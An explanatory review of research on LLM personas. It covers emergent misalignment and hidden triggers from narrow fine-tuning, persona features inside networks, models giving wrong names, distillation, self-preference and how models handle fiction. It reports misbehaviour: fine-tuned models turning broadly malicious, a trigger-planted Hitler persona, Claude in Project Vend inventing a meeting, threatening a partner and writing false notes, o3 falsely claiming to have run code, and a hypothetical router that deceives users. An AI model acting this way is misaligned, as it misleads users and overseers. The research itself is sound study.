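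Dubiński and colleagues studied such cues systematically. Their GPT-4.1 models trained on educational insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers presented the same questions as preparation for a class, in wording similar to the training requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

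Mixing bad data with good data also produced hidden triggers. In one experiment, 20% of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. Its rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on standard questions, but reached 25% when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string.

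These results fit the view that a model has a distribution of personas, which the context narrows down. Dubiński and colleagues themselves use the term "conditional personas". The results are much harder to explain if the model has a single Assistant character that training has made better or worse.

Some triggers, though, don't seem to work through reasoning about character. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With that prompt, the finished models called themselves Hitler nearly every time in the format used for the 90 answers, and without it most of them almost never did. But "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced the Hitler persona at a substantial rate. The two instructions have opposite meanings, so the words they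 share seem to have mattered more here than what they mean.

### Telling a model about an assistant

In the experiments so far, the models learned from examples of behaviour. If the Assistant is a character the model knows about, written facts about that character should also change the model's behaviour. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested this with invented chatbots. The training text contained many differently worded statements that a chatbot called Pangolin responds in German, but no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

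The researchers varied the prompt to check that the model had absorbed the fact and wasn't reciting a familiar passage. One version asked how Pangolin would respond to a question about the weather, and another presented Pangolin as a function in a programming console. The training data included demonstrations for some chatbots. Oryx, for example, notes that it is Oryx and must therefore respond in French, then does so. From these demonstrations, the model could have learned a general habit of looking up a chatbot's description and acting on it.

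This shows that statements about a character can direct behaviour without examples. It doesn't show that the model has a detailed picture of the character, because a stored link between the name Pangolin and German would be enough to produce the behaviour. The bird names are better evidence of a detailed picture, since the model had to supply the other features of the 19th century itself.

Marks and colleagues cite a later experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) only when it is being evaluated. After this training, the model added type hints when the prompt stated that it was being evaluated, and also when it could infer this.

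A model may use stories about AI to fill gaps in the same way. When Anthropic researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training rewarded this goal, and suggest that the model drew on familiar AI characters. The opening had already committed the speaker to a secret goal, so the completion shows what kind of character the model treated as likely to have one. It isn't evidence that Claude has such a goal in normal use.

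### Persona features inside the network

All of this evidence concerns behaviour, but if post-training selects from characters the model already knows, the same internal features should also be active for those characters and for the Assistant. Researchers look for these shared features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

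*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) applied this method to GPT-4o. The OpenAI team trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from pre-training text, then compared how active the features were before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

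The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona", is active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned in the style of a comically evil villain, and turning it down reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

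Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice, which matches the prediction that training would favour a sarcastic speaker as well as a malicious one. But no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. The toxic feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a satire feature did produce errors. Fine-tuning seems to change the model's mixture of traits more than it switches the model to one malicious character.

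Similar evidence exists for ordinary traits. Marks and colleagues report that one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when a character in a story does. In the same model, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active when people in ordinary text show those traits. Adding these features to the activations made the Assistant show the same traits.

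Chen and colleagues (2025) generalised this with *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or a tendency to make things up. Prompts, examples in the conversation and fine-tuning all shift the activations along these directions. This suggests that training a model on a trait and prompting it for that trait work partly through the same internal mechanism.

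Lu and colleagues found an "assistant axis", which *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* describes as the direction along which a tuned model's personas differ most. The Assistant is at one end, close to helpful human professionals. Steering toward the other end made models stop identifying as AI assistants, and emotional conversations moved them the same way without any steering. Base models have the same axis, where it seems to represent helpful human characters, so post-training cannot have created it from nothing.

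*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes read emotional content from base models as accurately as from their post-trained versions, although post-training rearranged the representations.

Marks and colleagues point out a bias in this kind of evidence. Features that come from ordinary text may be easier for people to interpret than features that post-training creates, so researchers may mostly find the former. Post-trained models do have some features of their own, such as ones for refusing requests. Minder and colleagues put these at less than 1% of the total in one comparison, but a small number of new features could still have a large effect.

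### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence against erosion as the main cause when they repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. This version misbehaved only in a few narrow areas before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the safety-trained model.

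*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) attributes emergent misalignment to a breakdown in how the model handles personas. Alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four models it tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen series. A model that had instead selected a villain persona should play it consistently and still be able to play other characters on request, while a model whose personas have collapsed should do both badly.

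Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment. Such a quick recovery suggests that the helpful Assistant persona was still available to the model. The recovery may be incomplete, since Dubiński and colleagues still found 0.41% misaligned answers under a coding prompt after training on 10,000 examples of harmless chat.

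### Does the persona explain everything?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains, and describe a range of views. At one extreme is the "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the underlying model has its own goals and could drop the mask. At the other extreme, the model is a neutral program, like an operating system, running a simulation in which only the characters have goals.

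The "router", a simple mechanism that picks which persona to use, is between the two. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case the system deceives its users although neither character is lying, and anyone who checked only the characters for dishonesty would miss the deception.

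Another character may also be playing the Assistant, such as an actor who distorts the part. Or the Assistant may be a character in a story with its own plot, in which case even a sincere Assistant could turn bad as part of that plot.

One of their experiments shows how hard it is to choose between these views. The researchers wrote a user's message that offered two tasks and let a coin toss decide between them. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the *user's* words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, the model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while its base model typically chose each side about half the time.

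A pure simulator of users should have no preference about the coin. The shoggoth view can explain the result as the model's own preference, and the operating-system view can explain it as the Assistant's traits leaking into other characters. Or the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The experiment rules out only the strictest version of the operating-system view, in which a post-trained model only predicts text.

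The way models behave without the usual chat formatting is also evidence against a strong shoggoth, a hidden agent with its own aims. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without that formatting, it continued the line as part of a data file, as a base model might. A hidden agent would presumably show some sign of its aims outside the chat format, and in most cases the researchers saw none.

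The paper also lists evidence that seems to contradict its account. Chatbots have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it in its answer and then corrected itself. Meaningless strings of text can make some models comply with harmful requests, although no plausible character would be persuaded by them.

One explanation for a model's strange errors is that it is trying to portray a human-like Assistant and doing it badly, just as a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will give characters the same mistake. This is plausible for arithmetic slips. But if human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour is explained as a poor portrayal, very little could refute it. The theory would be easier to test if its proponents specified in advance which errors a limited model should make.

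### What longer reward training might do

The post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* objects that reward training does more than choose among characters, because it favours whatever earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would behave that way. Its main evidence is that under enough reward pressure, a model's written reasoning can become harder to read and less faithful to how the model reaches its answers. Choosing a more careful character over a less careful one shouldn't have that effect.

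The optimum for reward training shows how both sides could be right. It has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward acting as evidence. When the penalty β is large, training mostly reweights things the model's existing characters might say. When β is very small, even a slight reward advantage can outweigh starting odds of one in 10²⁰, so text that no character would plausibly write could easily become the most likely output. In practice, the model would have to reach such text in small steps, because it is rewarded only for text it actually writes.

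Experiments with reward training so far mostly support the persona explanation. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong answers, using only a score and no examples to copy. The model still became broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A score carries very little information about what an evil character is like, so the model must have supplied most of that itself. But these were short training runs on a model that already knew many characters, so they can't show what happens when reward training makes up most of a model's training.

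Marks and colleagues accept that this could weaken their account. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, with no human characters to draw on. They expect language models to keep reusing personas as long as their work consists of conversations that a knowledgeable, helpful person could have. They see more risk in training on tasks far from human experience, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression from working with the models every day is that the persona account did not become a worse guide to how chatbots behave. They don't offer a measurement to support this.

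## What models say when asked what they are

Asking a model what it is can show which character it is playing, and the answers also distinguish the senses of "average" quite well. People wrote most of the text that models learn from, so a pooled average would usually claim to be a person. A model that always picked the most common AI name would call itself ChatGPT. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a set of experiments from 2026, reports that the training text of OLMo-3, an open model, mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, a ratio of about 950 to 1. A blend might give mismatched answers, such as "Claude, made by OpenAI". Under the context-weighted mixture, the name should change with the language and style of the conversation.

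"What are you?" combines three questions: whether the speaker is a person or a program, what its name is and who made it, and whether the answer draws on any knowledge the model has of itself. A model can correctly say that it is an AI but name the wrong company as its maker. A model that gives its correct name may only be repeating it from the system prompt.

### Person or program

Before any post-training, OLMo-3-32B named an AI model in half of its answers to 22 identity questions. The researchers formatted each question as a transcript with the labels "User" and "Assistant". Those labels and the questions themselves seem to have been enough to make the model answer as an AI this often, despite all the human speakers in its training text. When asked casually who it worked for, the base model replied that it was an AI assistant there to help.

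Post-trained assistants still sometimes write as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", "our bodies" and "our biology". *The persona selection model* treats this as a sign that the Assistant draws on human characters. But popular science writers nearly always explain evolution in the first person plural, and a model that had learned this convention would do the same without describing itself.

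In a stranger case, OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It explained one error by saying it had miscopied a number from the screen because the number ran onto a second line. A programmer might well say such things when reporting on their work, which is what o3 was supposed to be doing, though no convention of explanatory prose calls for them.

The best-documented case of a model talking as if it were human comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. On 31 March the model invented a conversation about restocking with a woman named Sarah at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that Sarah didn't exist, the model threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person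 at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the model tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, where security had told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person.

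Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. The system prompt called the model "a digital agent", but it also described the model as a business owner with a name, an email address and a home office. In ordinary text, a speaker who fits that description is usually human. Once the conversation included a visit to sign a contract, it was also more consistent to continue as a speaker with a body. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same prompt produced nothing similar for weeks.

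### How often models give the wrong name

A 2026 survey asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" with no system prompt. Each model answered eight questions in each of eight languages, five times each, for a total of 320 answers. About 8% of all answers gave a name other than the model's own. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in at most three of its 320 answers (under 1%).

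The 60% is a poor measure of how confused a typical model is, because a model that gives a wrong name 0.3% of the time has a 62% chance of doing so at least once in 320 independent tries. The 8% is also far from typical. Half of the models together contributed less than half a percentage point of it, so the other half gave more than 90% of the wrong names.

Models misnamed themselves least often in English and most often in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 did so only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese.

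Some models usually gave the same wrong name when they misidentified themselves. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5, all from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95–100% of the time. The post-trained OLMo models mostly said ChatGPT. Perceptron Mk1, by contrast, gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but these were spread over more than a dozen identities, none of which accounted for half of them.

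The sweep also included leading questions ("Are you X?") with ten real names and three invented ones. Models answered yes most often for Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and almost never for Mistral or Llama. If the answers depended only on how common each name was in the training text, ChatGPT should have come first.

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier sweep of 102 models, found that more than a third gave a wrong name. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, and its written reasoning included the words "As ChatGPT, I should respond". In Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, when asked its name, but said DeepSeek had made it when asked about its developer. Each answer makes sense by itself, so the model seems to have adopted a different assistant's identity each time rather than blending the two.

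*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that 11 of 41 commercial models named the wrong developer. Five of the 11 named OpenAI, and six never gave the right answer in repeated attempts. The paper attributes the errors to training data contaminated with text from other companies' models.

The rising share across these counts, from 27% to more than a third to 60%, doesn't mean that models are getting worse. The sweep of 102 models made only 56 requests to each. With 56 requests, a model with a 0.3% error rate has about a 15% chance of giving a wrong name at least once. With 320 requests, the chance is 62%.

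### Learning a name from a style

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* tested whether a model can pick up a name that never appears in its fine-tuning data. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions, written by several "teacher" models and by people. They removed every item that mentioned a model, an AI company or AI in general. Then they briefly fine-tuned open models on one teacher's answers and asked them each of the 22 identity questions eight times.

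Before any of this training, the OLMo-3-32B base model called itself GPT in 25.6% of answers, Claude in 4.0%, DeepSeek in 4.0% and Gemini in 2.3%. GPT led DeepSeek by about 6 to 1, far less than the 950 to 1 ratio in mentions. The gap is unsurprising because most text that mentions ChatGPT is people discussing it. A better guide would be how often speakers in the text introduce themselves by each name, but nobody has counted this.

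Even training on the human-written answers raised the GPT figure to 45.5%. Part of the increase came from the model naming some AI more often, in 62.5% of its answers instead of 50%. The rest probably arose because a question followed by a helpful answer suggests an AI assistant, and the model defaults to the most famous one when nothing indicates which assistant it is.

A more specific cue can override it. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the GPT figure to 70.5%. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, the model called itself Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on the human answers. That multiplies the odds of "Claude" by about 39, slightly more than the combined effect of two sixfold cues in the goldfish example. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

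The explanation the researchers favour is that recent training text contains many conversations with chatbots, so a base model has already learned what Claude's prose looks like and that its speaker goes by Claude. Fine-tuning makes the model write that way, and the name follows from the style. Three details support this:

- Across nine base models, the effect grew with the date of the training text. It was absent in Pythia, whose training text is older than ChatGPT.
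- The newest teachers generally passed on their names less well, as one would expect if the web has more examples of how older models write.
- Fine-tuned models mostly named an older, better-known relative of their teacher. A Qwen model that had learned from Sonnet 4 introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To test how much of the effect depended on style, the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English without any formatting. One answer began "Me talk place names by country." Nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of the three models tested. In DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the original 66 percentage points remained, so the content of the answers seems to have mattered as well.

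The acquired identity could be shallow. A large Qwen3.5 model called itself Claude in 40.3% of answers after the Claude training, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. But when asked about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China in all five samples, while Sonnet 4 called its status "complex and contested". These were exploratory experiments with one training run per condition, so small differences between models may be noise.

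### Does a wrong name show copying?

When a model gives the wrong name for itself, people often take it as a sign of *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The method is common and legitimate when a company applies it to its own models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot, whose Kimi models consistently call themselves Claude, accounted for more than 3.4 million of those exchanges, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*.

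That match makes distillation a reasonable suspicion in Kimi's case. The filtered-data experiment strengthens it by showing that deleting every "Claude" from the copied answers wouldn't necessarily remove the name. But the same experiment shows that base models give other companies' names before anyone has fine-tuned them on a teacher's answers. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much more often distilled models give the name than other models do. Nobody has measured either rate, but suppose that 60% of models distilled from Claude call themselves Claude, and that 20% of comparable models not distilled from it do too. Hearing the name would then triple the odds of distillation, which would raise a 25% probability to 50%.

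Several of the wrong names are hard to explain as the result of training on another model's outputs. If that explained all of them, Anthropic would have trained Claude Sonnet 4.6 on outputs from both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but only for conversations in Chinese. The prompt's language is a simpler explanation. In recent web text, an assistant speaking Chinese is much more likely to be DeepSeek than one speaking English is, so a model that uses this cue will sometimes call itself DeepSeek when prompted in Chinese. A reader's comment on the 102-model sweep describes a similar effect in older models, saying that some trained on text written before 2022, and never trained to give a particular name, claimed to be Siri or Alexa.

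The language effect predates the current dispute. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) list a case in which Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin. They found identity confusion in 7 of 27 models and compared the models' outputs to check for copies. The outputs differed widely, so Li and colleagues concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations. The comparison is good evidence against a relabelled copy of another company's model, but weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained partly on another's answers could still produce quite different text overall.

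Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, took the opposite view and used wrong identities as a measure of distillation. With prompts meant to get past a model's trained answer, they obtained these rates of false claims to be another known model:

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
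| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the base models are more heavily distilled. But developers make the post-trained version by training the base version further, so both versions have learned from the base model's training text. The fall from 20.8% to 0.1% therefore can't mean that less copying took place. It is much more likely to result from teaching the model its name. Since a few examples of "I am Qwen" can bring the measure almost to zero, it isn't a measure of distillation.

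Many of the differences between models probably come from how thoroughly developers teach them their names. This would also explain Qwen2.5's perfect record in Chinese, if most of its identity examples were in that language. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models indirectly about their origins and found that neighbouring versions differed greatly in how often they misidentified themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave a wrong identity in 61% of conversations and K2.6 in 11%, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-Plus did so in 74% and 3.6-Plus in 14%. They suggest stronger identity training as a possible cause but describe their results as correlational.

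The answer can also change without a new version of the model. In a small test on 17 July 2026, Kimi K3 gave its name as Kimi in six of ten runs and as Claude in the other four. Three days later, the answer was Kimi in all ten runs. Moonshot had probably changed how it ran the model, which would not change the data the model had learned from.

### Preferences that follow the name

A name in the prompt can affect more than how a model introduces itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the main task, the model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and had to write one of the names beside each word. A pairing counted as favouring GPT if it put GPT beside a pleasant word or Gemini beside an unpleasant one.

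GPT-4o strongly favoured itself on the ChatGPT website. The effect disappeared when the researchers reached the model through OpenAI's programming interface, which adds no system prompt. They then added one line stating the model's identity, which was sometimes false.

| Setting for GPT-4o | Favours GPT over Gemini | Favours GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | 98% | 90% |
| Programming interface, no identity | 53% | 51% |
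| Told that it is ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| Told that it is the rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The models favoured whichever model the prompt said they were, regardless of which network was running. Average opinions of GPT and Gemini across the training corpus cannot explain this, because the training text was the same in every row. The models also didn't need an existing opinion of the name. When the prompt told them they were Kingo, an invented model, they favoured Kingo and the fictitious company that had supposedly made it.

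Lehr and colleagues tested whether seeing a name was enough to make a model prefer it. Telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" often increased its preference for the rival, so the name alone was not enough. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results, which they take as evidence that the models were not just playing a role. I find this less convincing, because a model could play ChatGPT as instructed and still do a poor job of being neutral. The models also linked pleasant words with "me" and "myself" when they had no assigned identity. People tend to write well of themselves, so this association could come from the training text.

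The reversals were near-total partly because the task forced a choice for every word. In more realistic tasks, the shifts were smaller but went in the same direction. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave a rating of 5.17 out of 7 to a job candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons involving job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 8 of its 12 and favoured the rival option in one.

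Giving a model a new name can also make its other behaviour more or less restricted. In the July 2026 tests that included Kimi K3, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 gave uncensored answers to 17% of politically sensitive questions about China by default and to 85% when told that it was Claude. Telling it only that it came from a Western laboratory had much of the same effect, so the model was probably responding to what the name implied about its developer's country. A Qwen3 model gave no uncensored answers, whatever name it was given.

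### What a right name shows

On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o's system prompt contained its name. When Lehr and colleagues removed that prompt and asked GPT-4o which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0, as did Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o's correct answer on the website therefore showed that it could use its context. A model that gives its name without a system prompt has learned the name in training, as it learned the capital of France, and could have been taught any other name.

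Asking a model how it knows what it is doesn't help much. In the sweep of 102 models, Kimi K2 Thinking replied that its identity was a property of its weights, training data and architecture. That is a reasonable thing to say about any neural network, and a model could have learned it from text about them. Kimi K2.5 was sceptical in one run when told that it wasn't Claude, and in another it conceded that it couldn't inspect its own weights. Qwen3.5 Plus first claimed to come from Google, then agreed at once that it was Qwen.

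A model would give better evidence of self-knowledge if it accurately reported something about itself that neither the prompt nor the training text could have supplied. The identity tests in July 2026 came close to checking this by asking models for their knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training text. The researchers changed only the name in the system prompt, which does not affect the real cutoff, but the models changed the date they gave to match the new name.

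## How models treat fiction

A single false line in the prompt can change which model a chatbot says it is, and the training text contains many more false statements because a good deal of it is fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a count showing that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, were fiction. Yet assistants don't usually treat fictional things, such as dragons, as real when they give travel advice.

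Three abilities could explain why a model seems to handle fiction correctly. It might recognise that a text is fiction. It might answer questions correctly within a story, for instance by giving 221B Baker Street as Sherlock Holmes's address. And it might keep the story's claims out of its answers about the real world, for instance by saying that Holmes never existed when a user asks how to hire him. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A simple classifier can often distinguish a novel from a biography without being able to answer questions about the plot. A model that answers questions about a thriller correctly could still repeat a made-up statistic from it in a history essay.

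### Where does Sherlock Holmes live?

On a general knowledge test, "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street" is true. *Telling the Tale* (2020), a philosophy paper, contrasts this with the case of a naive tourist near Baker Street station who asks whether the sentence is true. The tourist should be told no, because Holmes is fictional.

The philosopher David Lewis explained both answers in "Truth in Fiction" (1978). He read the sentence in the quiz as short for "In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes lived on Baker Street", which is true. Without the unstated prefix, the sentence is false. Mixing the two readings can lead to false conclusions. For example, Lewis had heard that the only building at 221B Baker Street was a bank, but it doesn't follow that Holmes lived in a bank.

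Stories leave most things unsaid, so Lewis also needed a rule for what else is true in them. He considers the possible worlds in which someone tells the same story as known fact. Roughly, a claim is true in the story if it holds in those that are otherwise most like ours. Conan Doyle doesn't say that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, but it is true in the Holmes stories because their London has the same layout as the real one unless the text changes it. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) adds that a storyteller normally purports to be telling the truth about things he knows, and that this act of telling is part of the story.

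Statements about fiction often omit the prefix "in the stories", so a language model has to infer it from context. Nearly every text that gives Sherlock Holmes's address gives Baker Street, so a model that averaged over all of them would give that answer both to a quiz question and to a tourist hoping to find him. A model that weights those texts by context can answer the two differently if it correctly estimates which kind of exchange it is in. Information also has to flow mostly from fact to fiction, so that the model applies London's real layout to the stories without telling travellers that Holmes lives there.

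*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, November 2026) offers some evidence on how models answer from a false premise. Sutradhar and Roger put false statements in a "facts" tag in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, and they then asked the model to plan a trip to Canada's capital. When the model went along with a false statement, it nearly always mentioned that the statement came from the prompt, which is much like keeping Lewis's prefix.

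The researchers also translated the model's intermediate activations into the words they pointed towards. Just after a false statement, an average of 0.53 of the top ten words were ones like "wrong" or "incorrect", compared with 0.007 after a true statement. The model's activations therefore distinguished false statements from true ones before it began to answer. However, the prompt called all the statements facts, so the result applies to false premises in general rather than to stories specifically.

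### Recognising fiction from its wording

Fiction is usually recognizable from its wording. In *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, Piper and Zhou (2024) trained a classifier on books published since 2001, using only the frequency of broad categories of words. It separated fiction from non-fiction with an F1 score of 0.97. The most useful categories were verbs of perception and nouns for body parts, both of which are more common in fiction.

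Piper and Zhou also trained BERT, a 2018 Google language model that fills in missing words, to classify short passages. It scored 0.80 on single sentences and 0.90 on five-sentence passages. If the sentences were independent evidence, a majority vote across five of them, each classified correctly 80% of the time, would be right about 94% of the time. The lower actual score suggests that neighbouring sentences partly repeat the same cues. A paragraph is still enough to estimate well whether a text is fiction, and a large language model has access to the same cues.

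An invented story can have the style of a history book, so wording alone doesn't reliably show whether a text is fiction. Piper and Zhou asked GPT-4 for 100 made-up stories full of historical dates and social groups, with no descriptions of anyone's body. A classifier trained on contemporary books recognised none of them as fiction, while one whose training examples of fiction were folk tales recognised nearly all of them. Language models are trained on both contemporary books and folk tales, but a model could still fail to recognise an invented story if its style appeared only in factual writing in the training data.

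### The "real or fictional?" measure

Recognising a fictional passage is different from knowing that something mentioned in it doesn't exist. Sutradhar and Roger tested the second with a measure that Nutter and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2026. The prompt asks "Is Sherlock Holmes real or fictional?" and begins the answer with "It is". The model's probabilities for the next word then give

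$$p(e)=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real})+P(\text{fictional})}$$

where e is the thing in question. The researchers averaged p(e) over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. *Reality separation* is the average p(e) for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones. A perfect score is 1, and a model that called everything real would score 0.

Each fictional item has a real counterpart of the same type. One set uses famous fiction, pairing Holmes with Arthur Conan Doyle and Hogwarts with Eton. The other uses names the researchers expected no model to have seen, such as the mineral orrenite (paired with olivine) and the Ondari River (paired with the Irrawaddy).

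They then applied *synthetic document finetuning*, which is further training on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false claim, and averaged the results. The table shows the average probability of "real" for each group.

| Comparison | Real things | Fictional things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
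| Famous fiction, original model | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous fiction, after training | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Invented names, original model | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented names, after training | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The model's confidence in real things held steady, so the whole drop for invented names came from the model accepting more of them. Each copy had learned only one false claim, yet it became much more likely to accept minerals and rivers it had never encountered as real.

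The original model's two high scores probably have different causes. It could have learned from its training text that Hogwarts is fictional, but no text could have taught it that orrenite is. The simplest explanation is that it labels unfamiliar names as fictional. The real items in the test, such as olivine and the Irrawaddy, probably appeared in its training text, so this rule would score very well. It would fail on a real village or beetle that never appeared there, but the test includes nothing that obscure.

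The same rule would explain why training hurt one score much more than the other. Thousands of confident documents about something that doesn't exist are evidence that unfamiliar things can be real, but not that Hogwarts is real.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inventions

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of well-known and unknown fictions. The researchers showed 21 open models a list of 100 statements, followed by a true statement that the model had to call true, false or neither. Some lists contained fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used newly invented names, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The researchers counted a *retraction* when a model called a statement true without the list but not after reading it.

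For statements about real cities, the median retraction rate was 51% or 53% after unfamiliar names, depending on how the researchers had created the names, and 27% after fictional places. The rate was only 17% after lists that contained only statements that were correct in their own stories. Definitions of words showed the same pattern, with rates of 49% and 67% for the two kinds of unfamiliar names, compared with 34% and 29% for fiction.

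This could mean that models disregard familiar fiction. The gap between 27% and 17% would also make sense if models represent what is true in the stories, although the correct statements are probably also more familiar. Fiction still had a considerable effect, since more than a quarter of the true statements about cities were no longer classified as true after a list about places like Bikini Bottom.

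The higher retraction rates after unfamiliar names have another possible explanation. After a hundred sentences about places like Norminsk, a model might infer that the task is a quiz about nonsense, in which "neither true nor false" is often the right answer. Dies and colleagues counted that answer as a retraction. The true statements that models retracted tended to be obscure or ambiguous, as one would expect if the models were treating the task as such a quiz. One of these statements placed Lima in the United States (there is a Lima in Ohio).

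The researchers repeated the comparison with probes, retraining them with the invented statements labelled as true. Fewer than 2% of the statements about cities then changed status. This shows that true statements occupy a fairly distinct region of the activations. Changing a probe's labels doesn't change the model's activations, so the result isn't evidence that the lists had little effect on the models.

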